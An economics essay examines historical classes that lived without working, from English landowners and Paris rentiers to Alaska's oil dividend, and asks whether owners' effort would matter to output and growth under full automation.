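Before the First World War, many people in Britain lived on income from property and had no job. The census of England and Wales counted them under the heading "private means", which covered people who had never had an occupation and lived on private income or allowances. Vision of Britain's *Persons without specified Occupations or Unoccupied, 1891, 1901 and 1911* gives the 1911 total as 52,432 men and 295,712 women. They were about 0.4% of males and 2% of females aged 10 or over.

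Most people of private means were women, and 92% of those women were single or widowed. Most people in the category were over 55, according to the census report in Vision of Britain's *Occupations and Industries*, and few were young men.

These figures understate how many people could have lived on property, because the heading was meant only for people who did no work at all. A landowner with an army commission would have counted as a soldier, and the wife of a man with private means would usually have counted as a housewife. The number of men under the heading fell from 93,381 in 1901 to 52,432 in 1911, but census officials did not believe the fall was real. They thought some retired people had claimed private means in earlier censuses to avoid naming their old trade. If they were right, it was still more respectable never to have worked than to have had a trade such as shopkeeping.

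The richest landowners were a much smaller group, numbering about 7,000 men and their families in 1870, according to *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, the London Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's history. They did not work for a living, and their class owned about three-quarters of the land in England and Wales. They also served as magistrates and as the Crown's representatives in the counties, filled the House of Lords, and held most of the seats in the Commons and the Cabinet.

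Much of this work was unpaid. Members of Parliament received no salary until 1911, and a magistrate's duties took time he could have spent on leisure. These men are good evidence that people with secure incomes will work for power, duty or the respect of their neighbours. They also count against a simple reading of Veblen, since English gentlemen avoided trade but were proud of public service. Some used their freedom for science, including Charles Darwin, who had family money and never needed a salaried post.

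Younger sons are weaker evidence because the eldest usually inherited the estate, so many of his brothers needed a salary. The New York Review of Books describes how aristocratic families used their influence to find them posts in the army, navy, public service, Church and courts. No one surveyed how squires divided their time between serving as magistrates, dealing with tenants and riding. Historians also know much less about landowners who mainly pursued leisure than about Darwin and the prime ministers.

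Landowners' incomes began to fall in the 1870s, when cheap grain and meat from North and South America pushed down prices. *Babbled of green fields* (Bentley, 1990) dates the financial collapse to the last two decades of Queen Victoria's reign and the great land sales to between 1910 and 1922. Taxes then reduced their wealth further, with the top rate of income tax eventually reaching 97.5% and death duties 65%. A magazine writer in 1925 thought that about a quarter of England had changed hands since around 1910, though the reviewer in the London Review of Books doubts that anyone could have known.

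Some aristocrats took jobs when their fortunes shrank, as the income effect predicts. They became company directors and minor colonial governors, positions that mainly required good manners and a title. Their taking these jobs suggests that many of them had avoided salaried work because they could afford to, not because they were incapable of it. An owner whose returns fell after full automation could do the same only if somebody still wanted to hire a person.

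### Paris before 1914

In Paris, living on inherited wealth was more common. In *Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2011) studied estate tax records from 1872 to 1937 and found that rentiers were about 10% of Parisians and owned 70% of the city's wealth. They call Paris a "rentier society", and define a rentier as someone who dies with less than her inheritance would have grown to if she had reinvested all the returns, which can include people who worked.

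They illustrate this with a man who inherits €400,000 at the age of 30. At a 4% return, the money would have grown to €1,328,000 by the time he was 60. He has only €900,000, so over those 30 years he must have spent more than he earned from work. He counts as a rentier even if he worked full time throughout. Their 10% is therefore not comparable with the British census figures, because it measures how many Parisians drew on inherited wealth, not how many had stopped working.

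Their later work shows how well the richest could live without a job. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2017), in *The End of the Rentiers*, calculate what an heir needed to save to leave her own heir in the same position. Let *r* be the yearly income from each franc of wealth, leaving out capital gains, and γ the yearly capital gain. If she saves a fraction *s* of her capital income, her wealth grows at *sr* + γ. To keep up with a target growth rate *g*, she needs to save

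*s* = (*g* − γ)/*r*

An heir at the threshold of the richest 1% in 1842 inherited about 263,000 francs. Each year, this wealth brought in 4.7%, or roughly 12,300 francs, and rose in value by 0.9%. For her own heir to hold the same rank 30 years later, her wealth had to grow by 2.4% a year, so she had to save about a third of her income. That left 8,400 francs a year to spend, about 27 times what an average adult earned from work. Her family could live this way for generations without anyone taking a job.

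This arrangement ended after 1914. War and depression destroyed part of the wealth, and the state took nearly half of rich Parisians' capital income in the 1940s and 1950s, up from under 5% around 1900. Between 1912 and 1947, the average estate grew 6.5-fold in francs, while wages grew at least 90-fold. At the same rate of return, the income from an average estate could then hire only about 7% as many people as before. Servants fell from nearly 10% of the city's adults before 1914 to 3.5% by 1962.

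By the 1950s, rich rentiers had about a tenth of the income of their nineteenth-century predecessors. Piketty and colleagues attribute about half of the decline to taxes and think large fortunes would have recovered before the Great Depression without them. After 1922, many heirs who left large estates had to save part of their earnings from work. Estate records list property but not working hours, so they cannot show how many of these heirs would have chosen not to work in an earlier generation.

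Parisian rentiers became poorer partly because the people they wanted to hire became expensive. Full automation would probably reverse this effect. If machines could cook, clean and drive, an owner of capital would not need to hire anyone unless she specifically wanted a person to do the work. War and taxation would threaten her wealth as much as they threatened the Parisians'.

### Alaska's dividend

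Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. The money comes from a state investment fund that receives part of Alaska's oil royalties. The dividend is plainly unearned income, which a Qatari salary is not, and, unlike a lottery prize, it also goes to the recipient's neighbours. It was $331 in 1984, has usually been above $1,000 since 1996, and was $2,072 in 2015.

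Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied how Alaska's dividend affected employment. Because almost every Alaskan got the dividend, they compared the state with a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights so that the average closely resembled Alaska before payments began in 1982. They then followed both for about three decades. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise for every other state, as if each had started paying a dividend.

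The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, with a main estimate of a 0.1 percentage point rise. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. The researchers cannot rule out that some full-time workers cut their hours, or that people who had not worked before took part-time jobs.

If Alaskans had responded like Swedish lottery winners, the share with jobs would have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think local spending made up the difference. When every family has more money each autumn, restaurants and shops sell more and need more staff. They estimate from studies of other places that this would raise employment by about 1.0 point, which still leaves a fall of 0.7 points. The estimate for Alaska is somewhat better than that, but an estimate from one state can't be very precise.

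Differences between industries fit their explanation. People seem to have worked less in industries that sell mainly outside the state and so depend little on Alaskans' spending, but employment hardly changed in industries that serve local customers. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskan families of different sizes, which get different amounts, and found that larger payments reduced working hours. Because all these families live in the same economy, this comparison leaves out the extra jobs that everyone's spending creates.

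Of Alaskans surveyed in 2017, 55% said the dividend made no difference to people's work, 21% thought it had a positive effect and 16% a negative one. People can misjudge what affects them, but these answers give no sign that Alaskans have come to see work as unnecessary.

The dividend is far too small to test whether they would. In 2015, someone who wanted to live on $50,000 would have needed about 24 dividends. Nearly every Alaskan of working age still needed a job or a partner with one, so a preference for leisure had little chance to spread. Under full automation the payments could be much larger, but they would no longer boost employment, because machines would run the restaurants and shops where people spent them.

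### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members part of the profits from a casino on its land. Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* puts the payment at about $4,000 a year for each adult. A couple would get around $8,000, more than an Alaskan couple's dividend but too little to live on.

Randall Akee and his co-authors found that the payments did not affect how much parents worked, according to Jones and Marinescu's summary. The casino opened shortly before the payments began, and its hiring may have offset some of the temptation to work less. As in Alaska, the finding applies to modest payments in a place where employers were hiring.

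Akee, Copeland and colleagues report in *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* that in the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to children having about one more year of education by age 21. It also made 16- and 17-year-olds 22% less likely to commit a minor crime. The researchers think better parenting was a likely reason. These results count against the fear that unearned income makes the next generation aimless, at least in families that started out poor. They have little bearing on the children of millionaires, whom Carnegie worried about.

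### What a class without wages might respect

None of these groups shows that people who no longer need wages come to despise work. Alaskans and the Eastern Cherokee still needed jobs, so their attitudes had little reason to change. Most Qatari men still have jobs decades after the country became rich, but they receive much of their share of that wealth through those jobs. The English landowners are the closest match to owners who could stop working, and they had centuries to develop their own idea of a respectable life. They looked down on earning a living, yet many of them took on demanding public duties.

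The landowners' example may not apply to a much larger class. About 7,000 men shared roughly 650 seats in the Commons, several hundred in the Lords, and the command of an army, a church and an empire. If automation freed 100 million people from work, a parliament of the same size would have room for fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Public office would be a positional good, and most people who wanted it would have to settle for helping to run a sports club or serving on a parish council.

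The landowners also governed people who depended on them. A magistrate could see that his decisions mattered to his neighbours, and a colonel had soldiers to command. If machines ran the estates and fought the wars, these posts might lose much of their appeal, except perhaps where people insisted on having a human in charge.

Each group also lived beside a larger population that had to work. A Qatari official meets migrant workers every day, and a Parisian rentier had a cook and a maid. Leisure set the rentier apart only because her servants had none. If nobody needed to work, people might gain respect from what they did voluntarily, or nobody might care whether they did anything. These societies can't show which would happen, because in all of them somebody still had to work.

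## Whether economic activity would depend on owners' effort

Rentiers in those societies could be idle because other people worked. Many owners today do a large part of the work themselves, and output would fall if they all stopped at once. Smith and colleagues estimated that private firms' profits fall by about three-quarters when their owners retire or die early, which suggests that the owners did work the firms could not easily replace. If machines could do an owner's job as well as they did everyone else's, production would no longer depend on her work.

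Owners also save, which pays for new machines, and spend, which gives firms customers. They can do both without working, so some arguments that the economy needs active owners are about their saving or spending rather than their work.

### Entrepreneurs as capital

Running a business may be one of the last jobs to disappear. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat each job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that it needs a person until machines can do every one of them. If machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, and the tasks in each job are a random selection, a job with τ core tasks needs nobody with probability

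β^τ

At β = 0.95, machines could take over 86% of jobs with three core tasks but only 36% of jobs with twenty. A woman who owns and runs a car dealership hires people, chooses stock, calms angry customers and decides when to borrow, so her job probably has many core tasks. But the formula may understate her risk of being replaced. Tasks in the same job tend to be similar, so software that could do nineteen of hers would probably be close to doing the twentieth.

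Software already runs some online businesses. In *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI bought three companies and put its own AI system in charge of them. Monthly revenue at one has grown by 127.7%, while another still earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it. Nobody ran similar companies with human managers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of either result is due to the software.

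At present, money is a poor substitute for entrepreneurial talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and was much richer than Musk, but SpaceX went on to dominate the industry. Bezos could hire good engineers, but he could not buy a copy of the SpaceX team. An AI system that was very good at building companies could be copied as many times as someone could pay for the computing power, so an investment fund could start a hundred companies without having to find founders.

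Trammell and Patel expect entrepreneurs of this kind to be "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They think this would also change who gets rich. When a young firm grows quickly today, part of the gain goes to founders and early employees who had little money before, so existing investors don't receive all the new wealth. If the founder is a piece of software, its owner receives the founder's share too, whether or not she works.

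### What people might still decide

Even then, somebody might have to decide what the machines should be used for. Skyfall AI says in its announcement of the system that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. People might also want to choose which projects to fund, and courts might want a person to hold responsible when a project goes wrong.

Setting goals need not take long. An owner could tell an AI manager that she wants a high income, little pollution and nothing to do with weapons, and then leave the work to it. If her wishes were hard to put into words, she might have to look at some proposals and answer questions every month. Her answers would affect what her firms produced but would not make them more productive. She would have a better reason to stay involved if she could not trust the AI, because if she never checked, she might not notice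 that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

Choosing investments is more demanding, but AI could take over that job too. Trammell and Patel expect individual talent for investing to stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget could buy equally good AI advice. They allow for an early period in which a few firms profit from private knowledge built up over years, but they think this advantage would fade as the knowledge went out of date.

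People could stay in some jobs long after they had stopped contributing anything, because a human had to be held responsible. For example, a law might require a human director to sign a company's accounts and face prison if they were false. But the owner could pay someone else to be that director. If the law required owners to serve as directors themselves, production would depend on them, but only because of that requirement.

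Trammell and Patel also describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete, try out new products and respond to prices. People vote and spend their incomes, but make no decisions about production. If such an economy would work, competition between firms does not require private owners, let alone hard-working ones. So the view that owners' effort would add little to output seems right under full automation, provided the AI managers do what people want.

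### Owners with different skills

Before that point, some owners' effort could matter much more than others'. Edhan and Hellman mention related research by economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens on how financial frictions that differ between people affect the distribution of income as automation nears completion. When such frictions are present, differences in skill at managing capital can have large effects.

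Suppose skilled owners hold a fifth of all capital and earn 12% a year on whatever they manage, while other people earn 8%. The others want to lend to the skilled, but will lend each borrower only as much as she already owns. The skilled therefore manage two-fifths of all capital, half of it borrowed. Because there are far more willing lenders than borrowers, the interest rate falls to 8%. A skilled owner earns 12% on her own money and keeps another 4% on the money she borrows, for a total return of 16% on her own capital. An unskilled owner earns 8% whether she lends or not, so she can live on her capital without managing it.

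The average return across all capital is 9.6%. If the skilled owners retired, it would fall to 8%, so a sixth of all capital income depends on their effort. If everyone had an AI manager that earned 12%, the average return would rise to 12% and stay there regardless of who retired. Unskilled owners' capital income would rise by half, while skilled owners' would fall by a quarter.

### When machines pay for more machines

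Somebody still has to pay for the machines. Part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, which would shrink if automation cut their pay. Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without those savings, a condition they call "automation breakaway". They divide income into three parts: pay for human work, income from ordinary capital (*Y*ₖ), and income from "artificial labour" (*Y*ₐ). Artificial labour means AI systems and robots that do a worker's tasks but that someone can own and multiply. If owners save a fraction σₖ of the income from capital and σₐ of the income from artificial labour, breakaway requires

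σₖ*Y*ₖ + σₐ*Y*ₐ ≥ *T*

Here *T* is the smallest investment that would replace everything that wears out and also automate further tasks at a given pace.

The table gives an invented example in billions of dollars a year. Owners save 40% of all machine income, and workers save 10% of their pay.

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 96 |
| Pay for human work | 45 | 26 |
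| Income from ordinary capital | 25 | 24 |
| Income from artificial labour | 30 | 46 |
| Owners' saving | 22 | 28 |
| Workers' saving | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Investment needed | 26 | 27 |

In the first column, owners save too little to pay for the investment, and automation continues only because workers contribute $4.5 billion. In the second, owners can pay for all of it with $1 billion left over.

Output is lower in the second column, which illustrates one of Edhan and Hellman's more surprising results. Automating a task can reduce output if there is not yet enough artificial labour to do the task as well as people did. Automation still moves income from workers, who save little in this example, to the owners of machines. If that shift is large enough, the money available for further automation grows while the economy shrinks.

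Breakaway can also end. Edhan and Hellman prove that it lasts if the economy's next step never reduces owners' surplus when that surplus is already at its lowest permitted level. In their simplest case, automating a few more tasks has to raise owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the cost of continuing. This may get harder as automation nears completion, because the cost of a given advance is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. A step of the same size is five times as expensive at 90% automation as at 50%. Edhan and Hellman allow the required pace to slow towards the end, which could keep the cost manageable.

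The condition does not depend on how hard owners work. The owners in the second column could do no work all year and still meet it if they saved $27 billion of their $70 billion, or about 39%. If they worked long hours but spent two-thirds of their income, they would save only $23 billion, which would not be enough even with the workers' $2.6 billion.

Edhan and Hellman take the saving rates as given, so their model cannot predict whether rich owners would save that much. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a study of how automation affects households' saving, describes a pessimistic scenario in which automation reduces both consumption and the capital stock in the long run. This happens when many jobs are exposed to automation, workers move into worse jobs, machines quickly become obsolete and few people own the gains. Higher productivity,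 slower obsolescence and broader ownership reverse the result, and the study places today's economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

### Savers who never work

The typical owner's behaviour might matter less and less over time, because the people who save most would end up owning most of the capital. Take two owners who start with $1 million each and earn 10% a year. One spends 1% of her wealth every year, so her fortune grows by 9%. The other spends 5%, so hers grows by 5%. After 50 years they have $74.4 million and $11.5 million, and their ratio is

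(1.09/1.05)^50 ≈ 6.5

Neither has done any work. If the bigger spender took a job and saved all her pay, she would have to earn about $300,000 every year to catch up with the idle saver within the 50 years. If she earned $20,000 a year, she would finish with $15.7 million.

Skill at investing would also matter less than saving if good AI advice left little room for improvement. An owner who spent 1% of her wealth each year and used her own judgement to raise her annual return from 10% to 10.1% would have only about 5% more after 50 years than if she had earned 10%.

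Now suppose a tenth of owners spend 1% and the rest spend 5%, everyone starts with the same amount, and the return stays at 10% however many machines there are.

| Year | Savers' share of all wealth | Growth of total wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 42% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 82% | 8.3% |
| 150 | 97% | 8.9% |

The savers own half of everything after about 59 years. Growth speeds up even though nobody works and nine out of ten owners spend freely. Most of these owners have no interest in building up wealth, so a survey of them would be a poor guide to how fast the economy grew.

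Attitudes to risk would have a similar effect. Imagine an investment that each year either rises by 50% or falls by 30%, with equal chances. Its average return is 10%, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into only $105. Someone who keeps a third of her money in cash, and restores that balance every year, turns $100 into about $107 over the same two years. Someone who borrows, at no interest, to invest a third more than she owns ends up back at $100. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to put into a risky investment, an investor would keep a third in cash here. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly in this way would almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. An AI adviser could apply the rule for them.

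The obvious weakness in this argument is that a thrifty owner may die and leave her wealth to extravagant children. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to respond with trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly. They also expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. A trust that spent nothing would have 58% more after 50 years than the owner who spent 1%. The most successful saver might therefore be a trust rather than a person, and its success would not depend on hard work.

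A government could interfere with this selection. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum rate of spending for individuals, like the 5% that American foundations must pay out each year. If everyone in the example had to spend at least 5% of their wealth each year, the savers would stop pulling ahead, and total wealth would grow by a steady 5% a year instead of speeding up towards 9%.

### Whether owners would spend enough

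Thrifty owners could cause a different problem, because firms need customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which workers spend part of their pay on what the industry sells. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves *s*, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI. But the worker now has less to spend, so the industry loses sales of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

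where λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend in the industry, and η is the fraction of lost pay they recover through new jobs or benefits. If there are ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only a tenth of this loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all ten, even if all of them can see what will happen.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, owners spend nothing in the industry. If owners instead spend a fraction of their profits there, the problem disappears only if that fraction is at least ℓ/*s*, the lost sales divided by the firm's saving. Suppose AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000, so the firm saves $35,000. If the worker recovers 30% of her pay and spends half her income in the industry, sales fall by $17,500, and owners have to spend half of the $35,000 to make up for it. If she recovers nothing and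 used to spend 90% of her income there, sales fall by $45,000, which is more than owners could replace by spending the entire saving.

Owners' spending helps even when it is too low to solve the problem completely. If there are ten firms and owners spend half their profits in the industry, each firm behaves as if there were only 5.5 firms, so it takes into account more of the damage it causes.

Cheap AI makes the condition easier to meet. If AI cost nothing, the firm would save the whole wage, and ℓ/*s* would equal λ(1 − η). Owners would then have to spend the same fraction of that money as the worker would have, or a smaller fraction if she had recovered some of her pay.

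But owners who save a lot would not do that. With a 10% return, an owner who spends 5% of her wealth each year spends half her income, while one who spends 1% spends a tenth. In the earlier example, as savers come to own more of the wealth, the share of capital income that owners spend falls from 46% at the start to about 17% after 100 years. Owners put the rest into new machines instead of spending it on consumer goods.

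Whether owners' saving reduces total sales depends on what happens to the money they save. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which covers only one industry and one period, that money leaves the industry. In an economy where machines make machines, owners can buy robots and power stations instead of consumer goods, and the firms that build those have plenty of customers. Sales fall short only if owners want to save more than firms want to invest. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) excludes this possibility by keeping output at its potential level and setting saving equal to investment, but acknowledges in its appendix that many people fear such a slump.

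A shortage of investment seems unlikely while new machines return 15% a year. It is much more plausible while AI is replacing workers faster than firms can build new plants, or later, if returns have dropped to 3% or 4%. Owners' effort would not help in either case. An owner who retired and spent her dividends on travel would add more to other firms' sales than one who kept working and left the money in the bank.

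### Contests between machines

Besides consumer goods and new machines, owners could pay for what Philip Trammell's essay for Forethought calls "contest goods", which are valuable because of how much one side has compared with its rivals. His examples include weapons, cybersecurity, lawyers, marketing, religious evangelism and beauty products. Unlike lakefront houses, contest goods can be produced by machines without limit, and rivals may go on wanting more.

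Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 million, and each wins a share equal to its share of all the marketing. If they spend *a* and *b*, the first company receives

$100 million × *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The best choice for each company is to spend $25 million. At that point, one more dollar of marketing brings in one more dollar, and the two companies split the market equally. If AI makes advertisements a thousand times cheaper, each company still spends $25 million and gets half the market, but together they produce a thousand times as many advertisements. Many of these might be aimed at the AI systems that do people's shopping.

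Trammell explains that the share of income spent on a contest depends on how the contest is decided. In a lawsuit, both sides may eventually have such good lawyers that only the evidence matters. Further spending would then be useless, so the share would fall as lawyers become more plentiful. In a war, however, the larger force may nearly always win, even when both forces are very large. An additional drone would then remain just as valuable however many each side has, and military spending could take up an ever larger part of the economy.

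Rivals could therefore use up any amount of machine output without anyone having to work. Output would be a poor measure of whether people were better off. If the two companies agreed to halve their marketing, measured activity would fall, but they would split the market as before and shoppers would see fewer advertisements.

Rich people can also compete for status by owning things that produce an income. Trammell mentions sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and rocket companies, and notes that the purest version is a contest over who has the most wealth. Two people who cared about nothing else could in principle end up with almost all of it just by not spending. In the earlier economy with a 15% return and 12% growth, if two such rivals started with 1% of all capital between them and consumed practically nothing, they would own half of all capital after about 174 years. Economists who put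 wealth in the utility function would predict much the same of a person who loved wealth but had no rival.

### Ambition without a way up

Someone who starts with no capital could not enter that contest. Today people without money can rise through their work, by founding a company, making a discovery or persuading others of an idea. If machines did all of these things better than people, a person's position would depend mainly on what they or their parents owned when full automation arrived. The economy might grow very fast while the same families remained the richest.

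People who fear this worry that society would stop changing even while the machines kept running, because the powerful have little reason to change society and outsiders would have lost their best means of challenging them. Companies and governments might also listen less to people whose work they no longer needed.

Saving would not help an outsider much. At 9% a year, $10,000 takes 53 years to become $1 million, and everyone else's fortune may grow just as fast. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants to catch up with the richest to start accumulating early and take unusually large risks, although they warn that this will probably end in ruin. Trying to catch up this way would be more like buying a lottery ticket than building a company, because a fair bet that could turn $10,000 into $1 million succeeds one time in a hundred.

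One reply is that people do not need an economic reason to be ambitious. Tens of thousands of people pay to run the London Marathon every year, although nearly all of them know they will not win and a car would be faster. People write poems that nobody buys and fight bitterly to chair a local club. Full automation would give them more time for these pursuits, and machines that outperformed them would not necessarily spoil the experience.

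This convincingly answers the fear that people would be bored or passive. It is less convincing about power, since a champion runner has no more say than anyone else over what the robots build. Politics is the important exception, because voters may insist on human representatives however capable the machines are, and a parliament can tax fortunes, break up companies and change inheritance rules. As long as elections still controlled the law, a person born without capital could win office and change who owned the machines.
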